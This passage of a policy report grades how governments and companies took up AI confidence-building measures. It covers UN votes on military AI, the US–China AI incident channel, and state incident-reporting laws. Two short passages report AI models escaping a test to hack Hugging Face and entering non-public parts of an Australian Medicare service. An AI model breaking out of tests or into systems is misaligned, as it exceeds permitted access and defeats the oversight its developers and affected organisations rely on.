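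Member states vote on each draft twice. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. The totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024 the draft on autonomous weapons received 161 votes in favour in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 166 in the Assembly. The table gives the Assembly's votes.

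| Subject | Resolution | Date | For | Against | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Six, including Russia and the United States |
| Military AI | 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | North Korea, Russia |
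| Military AI | 80/58 | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear command | 80/23 | 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

### Autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the first resolution on autonomous weapons passed with 11 abstentions. In the committee debate, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The resolution's language is milder. The 2025 version, which Austria tabled with 30 co-sponsors, stresses the importance of the role of humans in the use of force, according to Stop Killer Robots. "Role" is a loose word, since even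 a soldier who switches on a drone has some role in whatever it later attacks.

Russia has opposed all three resolutions. China abstained in 2023 and 2024. India voted against the first and abstained on the second. The United States voted for the first two and against the third.

The abstentions of 2024 are harder to interpret. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists fifteen abstaining states, among them Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, and says many of the states that opposed or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. These six also lie on or near Russia's borders and may have wanted to keep open an option that Russia was keeping open. None of them abstained in that autumn's committee vote on the broader draft, so they had no similar reservation about discussing military AI.

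In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore changed little since 2024.

### Military AI in general

Resolution 79/239 was the UN General Assembly's first on AI in the military domain. Governments had previously discussed the subject in groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In the Assembly vote on 24 December, five states abstained and 27 did not vote, according to the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The resolution received fewer votes in favour than the 165 the same draft had won in committee, probably because more states were absent. The United Nations listed Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua,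 Saudi Arabia and Syria as abstaining in the committee vote.

The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life. It encourages states to pursue efforts "at all levels" to address the opportunities and challenges, and to narrow the gaps between countries on responsible military AI. This request is broad enough that a government could meet it by holding a seminar.

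The second resolution, 80/58, was more practical. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had founded the REAIM summits, introduced the draft, according to UN Transcripts' automatic record of the meeting. Its ninth operative paragraph, reproduced by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, convened "informal exchanges in Geneva" for states to discuss the Secretary-General's report on military AI, "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps". The resolution set aside three days for the exchanges and asked the disarmament office for a written factual summary. The paragraph gives officials a date and a place to talk, but it does not establish a hotline, notifications or an exchange of incident reports.

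### Nuclear command

NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported that Mexico and other states proposed the resolution on nuclear command, hoping to prevent an AI fault from leading to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Its first operative paragraph, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over their command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This goes further than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use the weapons.

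Six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that did not. Another 44 states abstained. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, had abstained in committee.

The British, French and American votes are surprising because all three governments had already promised to keep humans in control. The breadth of the text does not fully explain the votes, since the same governments had endorsed the broader nuclear sentence in Seoul. A more important reason may be that the nuclear powers spoke for themselves in Seoul, whereas in New York a majority without nuclear weapons made a demand of them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, similarly lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear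 states among the resolution's limits, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

### What a vote can show

General Assembly resolutions express the opinion of the states that vote for them. Only the Security Council can pass binding ones, according to a Computer Weekly article on autonomous weapons. A vote in favour isn't a political commitment like the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed something about their own weapons. The states that voted for resolution 80/23 were mostly supporting a demand on other governments, since at least 115 of the 118 have no nuclear weapons.

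A yes vote on these resolutions therefore counts as stage 1, a mention, unless the text includes a promise by the voting country itself. Repeated resolutions may still build a norm that later becomes binding, but a rival learns nothing from the vote about how a country's drones or warning systems behave.

Support for the military AI resolution rose from 159 votes in 2024 to 167 in 2025, but the United States switched from yes to no. Losing US support matters more than gaining eight votes, because the United States has the most capable AI companies.

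A vote against is better evidence and is marked "refused". Delegations often explain these votes. In 2025, for example, the United States objected to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

That objection does not extend to every CBM. At the same session, the United States joined the consensus on a cybersecurity working group but insisted that the group's successor must not add excessive costs, according to its *Explanation of vote*. The working group had set up a worldwide directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which is clearly a CBM. The Trump administration could therefore accept a practical UN measure on cybersecurity while rejecting a broad UN discussion of military AI.

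Abstentions receive no mark because a state may abstain over a reservation about one paragraph, to avoid offending an ally, or out of indifference, and the vote alone does not show which.

### Reports and meetings

The Assembly's first resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI each asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many governments and campaign groups complained in their submissions on autonomous weapons that years of expert talks had achieved nothing notable. Bruun and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI was the first on that subject.

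These submissions show what governments want, but they are weak evidence of adoption. A government that asked for an incident hotline in its submission would reach only stage 1. Many such requests with little action would, if anything, support the claim that the powerful states had not responded.

The Geneva exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices and reports that nongovernmental organisations took part alongside member states. The exchanges match the proposals more closely than any of the resolutions do, because officials met to talk about the risks of military AI.

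Resolution 80/58 only partly matches the proposed talks, which had four elements: officials take part, their governments are rivals, the subject is the risk of military AI, and the meetings recur. The resolution provided for officials to discuss the risk of military AI, but it did not require rival powers to attend and scheduled only one meeting, so r = 2/4, or 0.5. The format also limited what the meeting could produce. A factual summary can record that several delegations favoured incident reporting, but it cannot commit any of them to report incidents.

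In October 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. The forum belongs to a new centre that had received money from all five recognised nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). So Washington and Moscow were helping to fund expert work on a subject they had voted against discussing in a UN meeting of governments. Their support suggests they object more to processes that could lead to rules than to the subject. But the forum is not an intergovernmental body, and Geiss was vague about what it would do, so it cannot count as the UN expert group on CBMs that Puscas proposed.

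### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running UN effort on military AI takes place outside the Assembly, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. In November 2023 they agreed to meet for up to 20 days over the next two years to work out "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", Human Rights Watch reported. That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or a voluntary text.

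Supporters of a treaty were frustrated with this arrangement and turned to the Assembly. Resolution 79/62 set up talks in New York that included every UN member for the first time, not only the CCW's parties. Secretary-General António Guterres had already called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries accepted a text defining these weapons on 5 September that year. The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva for a week in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked it to open negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's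 disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language.

Nakamitsu has a point. Rivals of Russia and the United States can learn more about the two countries' intentions from a text both accept by consensus, even a soft one, than from a stronger text they vote against. The Assembly can adopt demanding language over its opponents' objections, so that language does not show what those opponents will do.

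The outcome, however, does little to settle whether governments ignored CBMs. Binding limits on autonomous weapons are arms control, and a government may refuse them because it wants to keep the weapons. That motive wouldn't stop it from agreeing to markings for its drones or rules for encounters at sea. The talks are regular official meetings about AI weapons between rival powers, which seems to match number 2 on the working list. But they began years before CNAS and NSCAI published their proposals in 2021, so counting them as a response would give governments credit for what they were already doing.

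### Whether the civilian resolutions belong in the count

The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on civilian AI. In March 2024 it adopted without a vote an American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that more than 120 other states co-sponsored, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July it adopted a Chinese text on helping countries develop AI skills and infrastructure, also without a vote. In 2025 it set up an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance.

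There are good reasons to include the civilian resolutions. Six of the eighteen measures on the working list are civilian. The American resolution encourages three measures on the list: common approaches to testing, reporting of AI incidents by users and outside experts, and watermarks or labels for AI-generated content. It also passed when the United States and China rarely agreed, yet neither objected to the other's text. The scientific panel could help too, because two governments that trust the same assessment of what AI can do are less likely to misjudge each other.

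The case against counting these resolutions as confidence-building measures starts with their scope. Their sponsors limited them to non-military AI, and they mainly address development, such as access to computing power and training. They give governments no information about how each other's systems will behave in a crisis.

The consensus has also broken down since then. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. In November the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected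 that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks there had begun. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Russia sponsored that draft with co-authors Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and the text excludes military uses of AI, as Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported. Russia has promoted a UN role in governing civilian AI while voting against all six military resolutions in the table. Counting civilian texts as military confidence-building would therefore credit Russia for a document that doesn't cover military AI.

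The fairest solution is to count the specific measures and leave out the institutions. The American resolution puts testing standards, incident reporting and watermarks at stage 1, because it encourages them without committing anyone. The global dialogue doesn't count as regular talks (number 2), because it excludes military AI. The scientific panel is a closer call, since it assesses research that others have done, but a lenient grader could still use it to put international research (number 13) at stage 4.

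### Stage and marks

The grades for military AI and nuclear command use the Assembly votes of 2024 and 2025.

| Resolutions | Measure | Stage | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (79/239, 80/58) | Regular talks (2) | 4 for the states that took part in Geneva | Refused: Russia and North Korea in both years; the United States, Israel and Burundi in 2025 |
| Nuclear command (80/23) | Human control over nuclear launch decisions (7) | 1 for the states that voted for it | Refused: nine states, six of them nuclear-armed |
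| Autonomous weapons (78/241, 79/62, 80/57) | None on the working list | Not graded | Refused: Russia in all three years, the United States in 2025 |
| Civilian AI (American text of 2024) | Testing standards (10), incident information (14), watermarks (16) | 1 | None |
| None | UN expert group on CBMs (12) | 0 | None |

The Geneva exchanges get a 4 under the same rule that gave the Political Declaration's single plenary a 4. This is the weakest 4 so far, and it will need a "lapsed" mark if no further meeting follows. A state that voted against the exchanges but sent a delegation would get the 4 and keep its "refused" mark, because voting and attending are separate acts.

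Britain, France and the United States rejected a demand that other states made at the UN in New York, which covered whole nuclear command systems. Their refusals therefore do not lower any grade they earned elsewhere.

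## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In December 2025 the United States voted against holding UN talks on military AI. Less than ten months later it proposed that the US and China warn each other about serious AI incidents, and within a week the two governments announced an agreement. The promised channel is the closest any governments have come to the crisis hotline, which is number 1 on the working list.

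### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to open a dialogue. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides announced no joint text, and no second round followed before Biden left office. On the scale, regular talks (number 2) score a 4, later "lapsed".

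Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in a year, first in Beijing in May 2026 and then in Washington, Shenzhen and Miami. The AI commitments date from the second meeting. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the two presidents agreed on the alert system at the White House in September.

A few days before that meeting, on 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

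The US kept export controls on advanced chips out of its proposal, and China had not said by the next day whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving out chips probably helped, since American restrictions had been China's main complaint in Geneva. The Chinese account of the New York talks, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described them as candid, in-depth and constructive, and as part of wider consultations on trade. On 24 September the state broadcaster CCTV reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI. That description omits the Geneva talks, but it helps explain why both governments soon announced a "next" exchange.

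### Two versions of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results of the visit late on the 25th, and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| Subject | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
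| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. Both governments reported the dialogue, its timing and the channel, so none needs the "one-sided" mark.

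According to Berkowitz, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two terms probably mean the same thing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", so "super intelligence" is the new American name for it. If the term meant only the most advanced systems, however, the American version would cover fewer incidents than the Chinese one. Officials writing the rules for the channel would need a shared definition, because the first argument in a real incident could be about whether the channel covers the system involved.

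In its own readout of the meeting between the presidents, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government was more tentative about the dialogue. It wrote that the two countries "can continue" it and that "AI must be kept under human control".

The summit also produced a military agreement that could matter as much as the AI channel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that, according to China's Foreign Ministry, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This is weaker than a signed memorandum, and its reported purpose does not mention AI. But if an autonomous vessel fired on a Chinese ship, the two militaries would need to talk to each other first, and a working line between them might help more than an alert from the Treasury.

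### Waiting for November

The September texts left the details for later. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to CCTV, quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. It said they still had to settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. It also warned that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise.

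The commentator is close to the state and had reason to praise the agreement, so the missing rules they list are probably a real gap. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows the official tone a few days earlier.

Neither government was quick to give details in public. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer suggests that another ministry was in charge, which would fit the talks' origin in trade negotiations.

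Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's summary of the prepared text, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Reports of the speech give no start date or procedure.

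The two accounts also differ on how far the dialogue had got. In Newsroom America's summary, the United States has "begun" it. The Chinese account, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), reports Bessent as saying that the two countries are "currently establishing" it. Both are paraphrases, and either is defensible given the September talks in New York. The channel was clearly further behind. Two days after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still in development.

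EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange. A week later, Abiri (2026) still described it as set for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin. It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue met before the month ended or whether the channel has opened. Diplomats sometimes hold a first working meeting without announcing it, so the lack of news is weak evidence that nothing happened.

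### The Shenzhen statement

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview:

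- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and SI should not act autonomously in major military actions
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Ships' automatic guns can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. A rule covering "any military decisions" would prohibit this, and neither the US nor the Chinese navy is likely to accept that. A rule covering only the launch of major operations would still allow it, since shooting down a missile doesn't launch one.

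Even the second version requires only that a human be "involved", whereas in Lima the presidents spoke of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general who orders an offensive is involved in launching it, even if software then picks every target.

The Chinese account does not report this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military operations, the dialogue or the incident channel. Neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor the Chinese readout refers to a joint text.

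There are three plausible explanations. Xi may have agreed to the military commitment and left it out of a short summary. Something similar happened in Lima, where China's first readout omitted a sentence on military AI that a spokesperson confirmed a day later. Bessent may instead have turned Xi's general words about human control into a specific promise, perhaps because Trump replied to them with a military example. Or the presidents may have agreed in conversation, but each side understood the agreement differently.

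The evidence slightly favours the second and third explanations. Bessent gave two versions in one interview, which suggests that he was not reading from an agreed sentence. Xi's general formula had already appeared in September's readout, so its return in November does not indicate a new commitment. Bessent also had a reason to present the trip as a success, in a week when the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to chips and he was calling some Chinese models "dangerous".

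None of this proves him wrong, but the "one-sided" mark is meant for cases like the Shenzhen agreement. A joint text, or a Chinese statement that mentions military operations, would remove the mark. Until then, Chinese commanders have no public Chinese promise to follow, and American commanders cannot assume one exists.

### What a working channel needs

A hotline needs several things besides a phone number, which is the easy part, before a message can calm a crisis.

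Each side needs a named office that is staffed at all hours and can reach the people who make decisions. Washington is twelve or thirteen hours behind Beijing, depending on the season, so two offices working nine to five would never be open at the same time. The contacts also need to reach people with authority over the incident in question. Finance officials, for example, can pass on a warning about a commercial model but do not command ships.

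An incident channel needs an agreed trigger, so that both sides know which incidents call for a message. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 a model OpenAI was training and evaluating entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, one official could have called the incident serious because a model had entered a government system without permission, while another could have called it minor because no personal data was known to have leaked.

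The two governments may also worry about different things. Lonergan notes that China treats AI as a risk to the rule of the Communist Party as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want a warning about a model that spreads political material, which American officials would not consider an incident.

A clear trigger also makes a lack of reports informative, which it would not be without a promise to report. If both sides have promised to report every model that escapes its developer's control, a month without reports suggests either that none escaped or that somebody broke the promise or failed to notice an escape.

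A hypothetical case shows why a fast response matters. Suppose an American AI model breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. An American official then calls to say it was an accident.

If the Chinese had already found the intrusion, an American call saying it was an accident is weak evidence, because an attacker would say the same. If, for example, the Americans would call in 90 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of attacks, the call raises the probability of an accident only from 50 per cent to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent.

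A call that arrives before anyone in China has noticed the incident is much more convincing, because an attacker who made it would expose the operation. If the Americans would make such an early call in 60 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of attacks, the probability of an accident rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.025), or about 92 per cent. A deadline measured in hours therefore matters, because a late alert may be almost no use as evidence.

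The two countries need to agree on what the caller should disclose and what the other side should do next. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that they have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one of them could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

Regular drills show whether the line works, whether the translators understand the technical terms and whether the person who answers knows which officials to alert. They can't show whether leaders will permit an answer during a dispute, as in 2023, when an American call to China's defence minister went unanswered.

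| Requirement | Public evidence by late November 2026 | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise by both governments | Matching texts of September | Yes |
| Contacts | No office or staff named | Not publicly |
| Trigger | Bessent's "serious incidents", undefined | No |
| Response time | Bessent's prompt alerts, without a deadline | No |
| Agreed message and reply | Left for the November dialogue | No |
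| Drills | Absent from both September texts | Not publicly |

The governments may have settled some of this in private, and they would have good reason to keep phone numbers and duty rosters secret. They would have less reason to hide which incidents trigger a report, because AI companies on both sides would have to know. A government can't report an incident that a company has not reported to it.

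### Does this overturn the claim?

The September agreement is the strongest single piece of evidence that governments did not ignore AI confidence-building measures. It is between the two leading AI powers, both of which published it, and it matches a measure that experts had proposed by name. Chatham House's verdict that competition had brought global AI talks "to a standstill" no longer describes relations between these two countries, and the concern that they were drifting away from international dialogue now applies only to summits and UN meetings. Bessent kept promoting the dialogue in November during a spying controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety days after Washington tightened its limits on chips.

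Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. If Wang is right, the channel has a better chance of lasting than the Geneva talks had, because more officials will have a stake in it.

The agreement is weaker evidence that governments have *adopted* a hotline. The public record contains a promise to build one but no sign yet that anyone can use it, so the narrower claim that governments responded only with words still holds.

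The channel also covers a somewhat different danger from the one many of the proposals were meant to address. Horowitz and Scharre wanted rival forces to be able to talk about autonomous ships and aircraft. Bessent describes alerts about "models", which suggests a system that escapes from a laboratory or breaks into a network. Such an incident could also start a crisis, but a channel limited to such incidents would not help two naval commanders whose drones had collided.

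Sceptics can add that neither government gave up much. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and he could accept the channel without adding any. Abiri also objects that an incident channel starts to work only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

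That is a reasonable goal for the next agreement, but not a good reason to object to this one. Crisis lines have always dealt with trouble after it starts, and governments accept them partly because they don't restrict anything else governments do. The presidents could agree so quickly because the promise requires so little. For the same reason, setting up contacts and deadlines will be a better test of their interest than the announcement was.

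Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could slow even those. Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Both warnings are fair, but distrust is also the reason for having a channel, because two governments that trusted each other would have much less need to explain that an intrusion was an accident.

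### The grades

| Commitment | Measure | Stage | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Crisis hotline (1) | 2 | None |
| Incident channel | Sharing of information about AI incidents (14) | 2 | None |
| AI dialogue | Regular talks (2) | 4 | None |
| Bessent's expected exchange of testing practices | Testing standards (10) | 1 | None |
| Shenzhen agreement on major military operations | Written code or joint declaration (6) | 2 for the United States, 1 for China | One-sided |

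The hotline is at stage 2 because two governments have committed to it but neither has published who will answer or what would require a call. How much of the proposal survived depends on which version is used for comparison. The working list's short entry has two elements, a direct line between rival governments and a focus on AI incidents. The September texts keep both, so r = 1. Horowitz and Scharre's version adds a third, that the line should serve encounters between military forces, which lowers r to 2/3. This difference matters less than the stage, because a one-sentence proposal is easy to accept in full.

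The same channel could also count toward number 14, since an alert about an incident provides information about it. A grader worried about counting one decision twice could drop that row.

The dialogue gets a 4 because officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September and both governments promised another exchange. This score is as generous as the 4 for the UN exchanges in Geneva. The texts include three of the four elements of the proposed talks, all but the focus on military AI, so r = 3/4.

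The Shenzhen agreement does not change either country's overall grade for a written code, because both already had a 2 from texts they endorsed in 2023. The memorandum on military crisis communications gets no grade because it is not an AI measure.

The dialogue would stay at 4 if a late-November meeting is reported, but might be marked "lapsed" a second time if reports show that no meeting took place. The hotline would rise to 3 if its contacts and triggers are published, or to 4 if it is tested successfully. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

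## Measures taken up by companies and national laws

Of the six measures that Shoker and colleagues proposed in 2023, only the incident channel to Beijing needs Beijing's agreement. A company can publish a system card, and a legislature can order AI developers to report accidents, without asking a foreign government. So companies and legislatures have taken the other five measures further than the two governments have taken the channel, though most of this work serves customers and regulators rather than rival states.

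### Incident reports

California has one of the most detailed incident-reporting duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

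New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its new oversight office must also accept reports from the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

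Foreign governments learn very little from these measures. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. A Chinese ministry could not learn from a summary counting four incidents whether one of them explained an intrusion it had detected. The EU's AI Office can learn about incidents at American companies, but it must protect confidential information, and it does not represent a rival of the United States.

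A serious incident in 2026 exposed another gap. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because of the law's definition, under which loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts when it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

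OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The gap matters for the US–China channel because a break-in that injures nobody could still look like an attack if the victim were a Chinese company. California's reports also go to a state office, while the federal government made the promise to China. Unless the developer told the federal government directly, a warning would have to go through the state first.

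Shoker and colleagues proposed a shared database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, which differs from what any of these laws require. They admitted that their workshop participants had not settled which behaviours would count as incidents or why a company would report them accurately.

### System cards and labels

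Developers already published system cards voluntarily, and California and New York have now made a version of them compulsory. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York copied the requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the model's release date, languages and types of output among the report's contents.

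Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. But in its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage such risks, so two companies could both comply by publishing documents that could not be compared.

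Any foreign government can read these reports, which makes them more useful to a rival than the confidential incident filings, but checking their claims is harder. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Shoker and colleagues also point out that cards often describe a base model, the version before a developer adds its final safety training, and that outsiders usually cannot get that version to repeat the tests.

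Outside auditors could help with the first problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company would hire an independent auditor to assess its internal controls. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Directors may learn a good deal from these reports, but a foreign ministry would learn something only if the company published them.

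Content labels have the strongest legal backing of the five measures, and China was early to require them. Its labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require online services to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

The 2023 workshop suggested that states promise to label their own diplomatic and security material, but neither law contains such a promise. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

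Weaknesses in watermarking would limit the value of such a promise anyway. Compressing an image as a JPEG can remove some watermarks, paraphrasing can strip them from text, and a forger can add a watermark to an authentic recording. Neither the presence nor the absence of a label therefore proves whether a video of a president is real. Some governments may also prefer unreliable labels, since states value tools whose use is hard to trace back to them, as Shoker and colleagues observe.

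### Testing among allies

Joint testing is the only one of the five measures that governments have carried out together. A network of public bodies that evaluate AI has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

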